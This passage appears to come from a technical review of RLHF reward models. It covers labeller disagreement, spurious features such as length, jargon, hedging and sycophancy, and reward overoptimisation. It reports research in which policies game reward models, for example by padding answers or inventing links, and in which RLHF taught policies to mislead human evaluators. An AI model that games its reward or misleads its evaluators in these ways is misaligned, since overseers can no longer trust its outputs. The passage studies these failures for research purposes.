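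To find out why, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark each answer as helpful or not and as harmless or not. On 73% of the pairs, its marks gave no reason to prefer either answer, and when the researchers read a sample themselves, they often could not tell the two apart either. Where the marks did favour one answer, they agreed with the human labeller on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on the Anthropic data, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times.

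So at least some of the 26% looks like doubtful labelling. The figure of 73% probably overstates the ambiguity, because two answers can both be helpful while one is much better, and a yes-or-no mark doesn't record the difference. The agreement between GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two language models can share a bias from their training text, and Revel and colleagues acknowledge that other labelling models sometimes gave different marks. The experiment covers only one size of model, so it can't show that small size caused the failures. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so a larger reward model that fitted every label would have learned many choices that the researchers thought wrong.

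### When tastes differ, the score follows a voting rule

Someone might ask for criticism of their novel and get three replies. Reply A is blunt, B is tactful and C is vague. Sixty per cent of labellers rank them A, B, C. The other forty per cent dislike bluntness and rank them B, C, A. No labeller makes a mistake, and the dataset has the same number of comparisons for each pair.

Reply A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a total of 1.4. C wins 40% against A and none against B, for a total of 0.4. The fitted reward model puts B first, even though most people prefer A to B.

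The reason lies in the Bradley–Terry loss. For a single pair, its slope is the predicted win rate minus the recorded one. Each reply's score enters the loss for two pairs, so the best fit is the point where both errors cancel:

σ(r_A − r_B) + σ(r_A − r_C) = 0.6 + 0.6

The same holds for B and C. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the replies in the same order as the totals. Solving the equations gives B a score 0.31 above A's, and A a score 1.24 above C's.

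| Comparison | Labellers who prefer the first reply | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

If a policy starts out equally likely to write A and B, training it on these scores with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would make it write B about 21 times as often as A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting that gives a candidate points for each rival placed below it. The proof assumes that labellers compare all pairs equally often, that there are unlimited labels, and that each answer's score can take any value. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly, so they only approximate this ranking.

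B is arguably the best choice here, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of labellers rank A last. But the result also depends on C, a reply that every labeller puts below B. Without C in the dataset, A leads B by 0.41. In practice, replies like C are whatever the developers' models happened to write, so the choice of models to sample from can determine which of two disagreeing groups of labellers has its preference prevail.

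Labellers could also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like bluntness falsely rank B last, the totals become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which voting theorists have long known about.

The Borda count also does not reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college and whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning it annoys 80% of users by one unit and benefits the other 20% by 20 units. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 units, yet 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns from the reward model to do so. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly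 by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

Liu and colleagues treat the choice of target as the central statistical problem when labellers disagree. A developer might want the average preference, each group's preference, each person's preference, or a compromise that no group finds terrible. If the developer uses a standard reward model, the target is the Borda count by default.

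### Giving each answer a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. One version outputs an average μ and a standard deviation s. It takes the chance that A beats B to be

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of score levels. A wide spread is supposed to mark answers whose value depends on something the reward model doesn't see, such as who is judging or what instructions they had.

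They tested this on Anthropic's data, where some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Mixing the two kinds of label without marking which is which creates a known conflict. For each model they calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' average scores rather than from the spread around each average. For the version that outputs μ and s, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the mixture, so the method detected the conflict.

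They also used the spread to make the reward model's scores more cautious, by scoring each answer at the bottom 1% of its range. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot to give answers it should refuse.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
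| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed score levels, both, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed score levels, both, bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version roughly halved the single-score model's failures but lowered accuracy by two points. These figures describe which of two prepared answers a reward model prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores, so the table doesn't show how a policy would exploit them. Caution is also the wrong response to some disagreements. In the Pell Grant example, the bottom 1% of scores is worse for mentioning the grant than for not mentioning it, so a cautious reward model would still favour leaving it out.

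Zhang and colleagues tried the approach on disagreement between people. They first trained ordinary reward models based on Llama 3 8B and found that a small gap between two answers' scores did not signal that labellers disagreed about them. The models' AUROC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen pair that divided labellers as more contested than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on, was between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing. A version trained to predict HelpSteer2's numerical ratings, averaged over labellers, gave a mean gap of 1.57 on pairs where labellers agreed and 1.34 on pairs where some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

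Two much larger reward models did no better, with an AUROC of 0.49 at 27 billion parameters and 0.40 at 70 billion. Other teams had trained them on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, it gives no support to the idea that only small reward models are overconfident about pairs that labellers disagree on.

| Reward model on MultiPref | Accuracy on individual labels | AUROC for divided pairs |
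|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 |
| Average and spread, winners only | 53.3% | 0.55 |
| Average and spread, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.62 |

The third row uses the loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which probably does poorly because the spread is hard to infer from the winner alone. A gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 1 predicts the same 84% win rate as a gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. Zhang and colleagues added the labellers' ties and their ratings of "slightly" or "significantly" better, which help to separate the two cases, and accuracy recovered fully. An AUROC of 0.62 is still weak for a detector, but it might be good enough to pick out pairs for a person to inspect.

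### Training on the split instead of the majority

A simpler approach keeps the Bradley–Terry model and trains it on the recorded split, so a pair with a 60–40 vote gets the label 0.6. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that, for classifiers in general, the split is a better estimate of how people would answer than any one person's vote, so a model trained on it should express uncertainty more accurately. For a Bradley–Terry model, this is equivalent to training on every individual label, because the average loss is the same.

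Zhang and colleagues found that training on every MultiPref label, rather than the majority label, lowered the model's average confidence from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where labellers agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most of them called a tie. The model's scores became less extreme everywhere, but it got no better at picking out contested pairs. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports a similar limit in detecting sexism in Arabic comments. Models trained on the split between labellers ranked contested comments only slightly above unanimous ones, with an AUROC 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple word-frequency method.

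The shortage of suitable data may be part of the problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared disagreement-aware reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters using four public datasets with several labels per pair, the largest of which had about 40,000 pairs. Developers with a fixed budget have to choose between asking more people about each pair and covering more pairs.

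When labellers disagree, a single score cannot satisfy both sides, even with a perfect estimate of how they split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) therefore argues for several reward models instead of one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) treats some disagreements as conflicts between valid interpretations, and cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent demographic groups.

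### Mistakes that labellers share

Collecting more votes on each comparison helps correct occasional slips, but it makes a shared mistake worse. If 70% of labellers prefer an answer because of a convincing but false claim, a single label is wrong 70% of the time and a majority of three is wrong 78% of the time. For example, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. Clicking the link would have exposed the error. A reward model trained on those choices learns to give answers with links a higher score, and a policy can easily invent links to exploit this.

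Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, argue that training can make a policy better at exploiting such weaknesses. Their policies answered questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer, and wrote programs. Human evaluators approved of the policies' output more often after training, although it was no more correct. Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. Those became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the explanations were unconvincing.

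Critics who reran the published code for the story questions attributed the result to the software, which had cut each story to its first 482 tokens. In most cases, the policy therefore lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. With no way to check the facts, it could reward only how persuasive an argument sounded. When the critics supplied the full text to both models, switched to a newer policy that could process it and let that policy reason before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward.

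Their rerun is inconclusive. They tested only one of the two reward models used for the story questions and did not repeat the human evaluations. When they cut the text again but kept the newer policy, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot be the whole explanation. The programming result is also uncertain. Its reward came from passing two easy tests, not from a model trained on rankings, and the critics found that about 30% of the problem descriptions had been cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from one of the reward models to imitate evaluators who have no time to read it.

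That defence is somewhat persuasive, because real labellers often judge long documents or code they haven't checked. But it makes the finding narrower than the paper's title implies. The experiment provides evidence about policies trained against judges who lack the text needed to check an answer, but little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches a policy to mislead people who can check.

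## Which surface features earn a high score?

A reward model can learn to favour a property that no labeller meant to reward if that property occurs even slightly more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Suppose labellers choose the longer answer in 5,570 of 10,000 pairs. Training pushes the scores of longer answers up on those pairs and down on the other 4,430. The surplus of 1,140 pairs shifts the parameters that respond to length towards higher scores for longer answers. A factual error explains the choice in its own pair far better than length does, but the model learns much less from it because hardly any other pair contains the same error.

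A spurious feature is a property that correlated with preferred answers in the data but does not itself make an answer better. Length is a borderline case, because longer answers often contain more useful information. If a reward model could detect that information directly, length would add nothing to its predictions and get little weight. The worse a model is at detecting what labellers cared about, the more its scores depend on length as a substitute.

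Optimisation then enlarges the preference. If a reward model detects only which answer is longer, and labellers choose the longer one 55.7% of the time, the best-fitting score gap is log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23. If a policy starts out equally likely to write a long or a short answer and is trained to the optimum with a KL coefficient of 0.04, it will write the long one exp(0.23/0.04), or about 300, times as often as the short one. A policy can also add words much more easily than it can get more facts right.

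### How much of the reward came from length

The 55.7% and the 0.04 are real figures from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Other teams had already noticed that answers grow longer during RLHF, but had mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models and policies from Llama 7B on three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers, ranked by upvotes on a public forum. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies, written by a language model that was told to be helpful in one reply and unhelpful in the other.

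| Dataset | Longer answer wins in the data | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation between score and length | Answer length before and after PPO, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 |

A majority of only 55.7% can produce a correlation of 0.72 because the correlation measures how closely the score follows length, regardless of how much the score changes. A reward model that had learned only about length would show a correlation of 1 even if each extra word added a thousandth of a point. The WebGPT model ranked just 61.5% of pairs correctly, so it had learned little else that could weaken the correlation.

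Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the rise in reward came from length by sorting the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing each group's average score before and after PPO. If the averages within the groups don't rise, the policy has gained reward only by writing longer answers. Improvement within the groups made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

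The 2% is less reliable than it looks. PPO had lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few answers from before and after training fell into the same length group. With the KL coefficient tripled, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less to gain from length. The calculation also counts the effect of anything that comes with length, including extra information, as an effect of length.

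### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then removed the learned reward model and trained the policy on a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

For WebGPT they set the target length L to 156 tokens, so a 156-token answer earns 1 and a 100-token answer earns 0.64. They kept the KL penalty. For comparison, they also sampled eight answers from the starting model for each prompt and kept the longest. OpenAI models, set up to imitate human annotators, compared the results with the starting model's ordinary answers on 500 prompts per dataset.

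| Dataset | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length formula | Win rate, longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

With 500 prompts, sampling error alone is about two percentage points, so the first two columns are practically the same. On this measure, training on thousands of comparisons did not improve on a formula that doesn't use the answer's content.

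Even if the automatic annotators also liked long answers, that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Without the KL penalty, training on the formula produced longer answers (167 tokens) and a lower win rate (53%). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages padding by repetition, since repetitive text is unlikely under the starting model, so the policy has to reach the target length by describing things more fully. If so, rewarding length improved the answers somewhat, and the learned reward models may have improved them in the same indirect way.

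### Where the length preference comes from

If reward models favor length because longer answers win more often in the training data, balancing the data should fix the problem. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy to 61.9%, so that model had learned something besides length. A policy trained on the Stack model's scores wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing also shrinks the dataset, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

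The RLCD result means that how often the longer answer wins in the training data can't fully explain the model's preference for length. Singhal and colleagues therefore recorded the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not that answer had won. The model thus seems to have learned to favor length from a fairly small set of easy pairs, and then to have done the same on pairs where length was misleading.

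Another change to the data worked better, though it didn't target length. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question was ranked above a preferred answer to a different question. To get these pairs right, a model has to notice which answer is on topic rather than rely on length. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The resulting policies did better than ordinary PPO on Stack, about equally well on WebGPT and worse on RLCD. Penalising length directly during PPO worked less well, because the reward then failed to rise on two of the three datasets.

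These reward models were weak by later standards. Unlike many later teams, their developers had not tried to prevent length bias, in which a score depends on an answer's length even when its quality is held fixed.

### When long answers lose points

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five open reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three belong to the Skywork Reward V2 series, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. One of the larger two led the public RewardBench 2 ranking. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, from OpenAssistant, the project whose reward model Revel and colleagues examined.

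Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with grade-school maths problems, where an answer can grow without becoming more or less correct. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times and picked one correct and one incorrect solution, with average lengths of 171 and 184 words. They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution at two or three times the length while keeping the answer, which raised the average to 477 words. A reward model without length bias should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often before and after the rewrite.

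| Reward model | Short correct solution beats the wrong one | Long correct solution beats the wrong one | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

When the solutions were of similar length, DeBERTa did no better than chance. It chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was also the longer one, so an ordinary accuracy test built from such pairs would have made it look competent at maths. The four newer models usually preferred the correct solution, but all were less accurate when it was longer. In those cases, the AllenAI model preferred the shorter, wrong solution 44% of the time.

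A labeller might also dislike a solution padded to 477 words, so a lower score for padding is reasonable, but it shouldn't be so low that a wrong solution scores higher. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. They reduced most of the gaps by deleting a single direction from the model's internal representation, so the length signal is fairly separate from the rest of the judgement.

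On RewardBench 2, however, the same four models tend to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. That calculation doesn't control for quality, and it mixes answers to different prompts, even though the score's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of several hundred general instructions and computed the correlation within each prompt, it was much weaker, ranging from −0.06 for the AllenAI model to 0.17 for DeBERTa. Best-of-n chooses among answers to a single prompt, so the within-prompt correlations are the relevant ones for it. A maths test and a general benchmark may therefore give opposite answers about whether a reward model has a length bias, and both can be correct.

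Other reward models show the older pattern of favoring longer answers. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, split RewardBench pairs by which answer was longer. FsfairX, which they list at 7 billion parameters, was right on 95% of pairs in which the better answer was longer and 78% of those in which it was shorter. For GRM, which has 2 billion parameters, the figures were 90% and 89%. Since GRM did about equally well on both groups, FsfairX's lower accuracy on the second group is probably not due to those pairs being harder.

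### Formatting, jargon and vague claims

Style affects GRM's accuracy despite the model's even record on length. RM-Bench, which Hong and colleagues used to test their remedy, grades difficulty by style. In its easy pairs, the better answer has more elaborate formatting and detail, and in its hard pairs, the worse answer does. GRM's accuracy fell from 87% on the easy pairs to 46% on the hard ones, and FsfairX's fell from 88% to 50%.

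Shinoda and colleagues give an example of such a mistake. The prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer correctly explains, in two plain sentences, that plants stop making chlorophyll and other pigments become visible. The other opens with "Sure!", uses bold text and several paragraphs, and attributes the red colour to a made-up "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the true one −3.0468. That gap corresponds to a predicted preference of only 50.4% for the false answer, but best-of-n would still return it.

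They also counted exclamation marks. FsfairX was right on 91% of pairs where the better answer had more of them and on 71% of pairs where it had fewer. For GRM, the figures were 94% and 86%. Exclamation marks probably do little harm by themselves, but adding them is about the easiest way for a policy to gain reward.

The two halves of a benchmark split like this may also differ in other ways. To address this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five properties by rewriting answers so that mainly one property changed at a time.

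| Feature | What the rewrite does |
|---|---|
| Length | Adds words without adding substance |
| Structure | Turns prose into a list |
| Jargon | Replaces plain words with technical ones |
| Sycophancy | Praises or agrees with the user |
| Vagueness | Replaces a few specific claims with many general ones |

For example, a plain answer about exercise mentions healthy blood pressure, and its jargon version refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis". Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the variants. Because any rewrite by a language model also makes small accidental changes, they had GPT-4o rewrite each altered answer to reverse the change, then compared the two rewrites so that both versions carried the model's habits. For each feature, they used 100 prompts and took the majority of three human judgements on each pair.

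Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs. All four were trained on an earlier Skywork dataset than the models in the 2026 audit. On average, they scored the list version above the prose version 89.5% of the time and the wordy version above the concise one 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the figure was above 50%, which is worse than chance.

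A high rate of preference for a feature is not always a mistake. People liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. Similar rates don't guarantee agreement, because reward models and people can prefer the feature on different pairs. The reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the flattery pairs. For comparison, two judges who each chose flattery half the time, independently of each other, would disagree on about half the pairs.

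To see whether the training data could explain these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the answer pairs used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, labellers chose that answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a model with no other information about the answers would learn to score those with lists 0.64 higher and those with jargon 0.18 higher.

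They then correlated each feature with the choices people and reward models made on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, which understates the problem because people, on average, slightly disliked the features that the reward models favored.

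The training data explain the preferences for lists and jargon better than the others, because both features are clearly more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. For vagueness, length and sycophancy, the link between the feature and human choices was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, so the reward models did not get their stronger preferences just by copying the labellers' average. They may have learned them from other properties that accompany vague or wordy text, or inherited them from the language models they were built on. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

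Replacing the reward model with a large chatbot as judge doesn't avoid the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models picked the sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about 50% of the time. Experiments that use such judges as the gold reward could therefore miss this kind of fault.

### Confidence

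Fein and colleagues tested how their five reward models treat doubt. They took questions with several possible answers from four sets, covering maths, general knowledge, academic subjects and reasoning, and wrote each answer in two ways. The direct version says "The answer is" and gives the answer. The hedged version begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". If a reward model can solve the task, they argue, its scores should follow this order:

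correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct. (The paper's text says "22.6%", but the figures for the individual models are in points and average to the same number.) The loss ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. DeBERTa had less accuracy to lose because it was already close to guessing. On the multiple-choice maths questions, all five models ranked the confident wrong answer above the hedged correct one more than half the time.

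The reward models also usually scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged one. The Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged version higher on only 0.7% of the maths questions. The one exception was the AllenAI model on a set of general-knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

Hedging makes a correct answer a little less useful, so some penalty is right, but an ideal reward model would make the penalty depend on whether the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues labelled answers as low, medium or high confidence and tested whether a reward model favoured higher labels on the questions it could answer correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for the best of the five models, 0.07 for the smallest Skywork model and zero for DeBERTa. A policy trained on such scores gains reward by removing hedges, whether or not its answers are correct.

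### Agreement with the user

A reward model may also score an answer higher because the user has already suggested it. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model gave the correct option its highest score. They then added a sentence to the prompt in which the user proposes an answer, and checked how often the reward model favored the user's answer.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a correct suggestion |
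|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |

The first column should be zero, because the reward model got every question in it right when the user had no opinion. Earlier tests of this kind also included questions the reward model couldn't answer, where deferring to the user is defensible.

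A weak reward model can pass the filter by chance, since one that scored four options at random would pass a quarter of the time. DeBERTa favored the user's suggestion about equally often whether it was right or wrong, and it favored another answer 40% of the time when the suggestion was correct. This looks more like unstable scoring than deference. The AllenAI model is a clearer case of sycophancy. It almost always favored a correct suggestion, and it switched from the correct answer to a wrong suggestion more than half the time.

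The rates also depend on the subject. The AllenAI model favoured agreement with 76% of wrong suggestions on the maths questions but only 27% on the general-knowledge set. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the rates were 51% and 12%. Unlike length or hedging, agreement with a user is often a good sign, because users are frequently right and an answer that accepts a correct premise is better than one that disputes it. A reward model therefore can't treat agreement as irrelevant.

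### The order of the options

All five reward models were more accurate when the correct option was in some positions than in others, though its position should make no difference. Fein and colleagues measured accuracy with the correct option in each position from A to D. On the maths questions, the standard deviation across the four positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 points. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, it was 15 points for DeBERTa and between 0.8 and 5.3 for the others.

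A similar effect appeared when the prompt listed the options in an ordinary sentence. DeBERTa did better when the correct option came last, while the newer models generally did better when it came first. A policy can't rearrange a user's question, so it has less room to exploit this than a preference for length. It could still learn to pick the option in the favoured position when it is unsure, and a developer who uses the scores to label training data would pass the preference on.

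### Whose style an answer resembles

The last feature in the audit is resemblance to the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers by 24 models and measured how probable each was under ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. An answer counts as resembling the style of one of the ten if that model assigns it a higher probability per byte than the median of the other nine. The comparison matters because clear, ordinary prose is probable under all of them.

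The correlations between resemblance and reward were weak, with an average size of about 0.1 for each reward model. That corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in how the scores rank the answers. Some correlations were stronger, and all five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled Qwen2.5 7B's output, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

The test doesn't control for answer quality, so quality could explain part of this. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to text resembling Llama 2 and higher scores to text resembling Llama 3.1, which makes sense if the newer model writes better answers. But DeBERTa gave higher scores to text resembling Llama 2. Resembling Llama 2 can't be a sign of both better and worse answers, so at least one of these reward models was responding to something other than quality.

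Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, give stronger evidence that reward models pick up which chat model wrote an answer. They built reward models on Llama 3.2 1B and trained them on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,400 people judged answers from 21 chat models. They did not give the reward models the chat models' names. To separate what a reward model had memorised from what it could predict without memorising, they trained it 25 times on different subsets of the data. Each pair of answers was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. They measured how much the model had memorised a pair by comparing its average confidence in the labeller's choice when trained with the pair and without it.

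They then trained a small neural network to predict these results from the properties of the answers, and used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a prediction among its inputs, to find which properties mattered most. On PRISM, the most important property was which chat model wrote the answer. The reward models strongly favoured some of the 21 chat models, mostly ones that people also liked. On pairs missing from the training data, the reward models did much worse when the labeller had rejected an answer from a favourite, or had chosen one from a chat model that people generally disliked. The drop in accuracy was smaller for pairs seen in training, which suggests that the reward models learned a rule based on which chat model wrote the answer and memorised the exceptions.

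The properties account for only about half of the variation in the reward models' results. Shapley values describe the small network, so they are indirect evidence about the reward models. The analysis also concerns individual chat models and doesn't establish whether reward models detect which company made a chat model. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

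Judging an answer by its author works well on average, because a popular chat model's answers are usually better. But it fails when the popular model makes a mistake, and it rewards a policy for imitating that model's style. Compliance had a similar effect. The reward models were most accurate when the labeller had preferred an answer that did what the user asked over a refusal, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models overapplied simple rules about length and compliance to new pairs.

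The reward models also memorised most strongly the pairs where the labeller had rated one answer far above the other, though one would hope that they generalise to such obvious cases and memorise the difficult ones. These pairs are easy to fit, and the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between its scores for the two answers. In a second dataset, where the competing answers in each pair came from the same chat model, a large part of the memorisation involved labellers with at most a secondary education. Almost all of them had joined in a separate round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed. The reward models had apparently learned to recognise that group from its prompts and choices.

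## What happens when a policy optimises the score?

At first the answers usually improve. If optimisation continues long enough, the proxy reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers have found this pattern with both human and simulated judges. Random error in the scores would slow the improvement but not reverse it, so it doesn't explain the decline.

### People judge the optimised summaries

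Stiennon and colleagues ran an early version of the experiment with human labellers. They used PPO to train a series of policies against a reward model from partway through their project, which was trained on about three-quarters of the comparisons they eventually collected. They varied the KL coefficient, so some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far away. Labellers compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with those the posts' authors had written.

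Under light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, their approval fell short of the reward model's predictions and then dropped, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. The researchers published samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 nats, which best-of-n could reach only by drawing about 10^109 answers per prompt. The policy's summaries were long, poor and full of odd mannerisms, although they still gave the gist of the post.

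Hand-written formulas have the same problem. ROUGE, a standard measure in summarisation research, measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples, choosing summaries by ROUGE or by one of three reward models. The summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those chosen by any of the reward models, and at a much lower level of human approval.

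They also checked how often their final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers. It agreed on 70% of pairs of summaries written by the supervised starting policy, but on only 62% of pairs written by the optimised one. However, labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the reward model may have done worse simply because the optimised summaries were harder to tell apart.

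### A reward model in place of the labellers

Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter gold model instead. A policy already fine-tuned on human demonstrations generated pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons with no labelling mistakes or disagreements. The researchers trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of them and kept the rest for testing.

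They then optimised the policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or PPO. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except those that tested the penalty's effect. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so they shifted the scores to make the starting policy average zero. They also scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1, so a gold reward of 1.25 is 1.25 standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

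One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a 12-million-parameter proxy chose as n increased.

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
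| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

A search over ten samples found the right answer, but a larger search replaced it with a wrong one involving a tornado. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this, and the regular rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the results:

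best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constant a describes how fast the gold reward rises with distance, and b describes how fast that gain shrinks. Both depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of preference data.

The researchers found these formulas by trying several on their data, so the formulas describe the curves without explaining them. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

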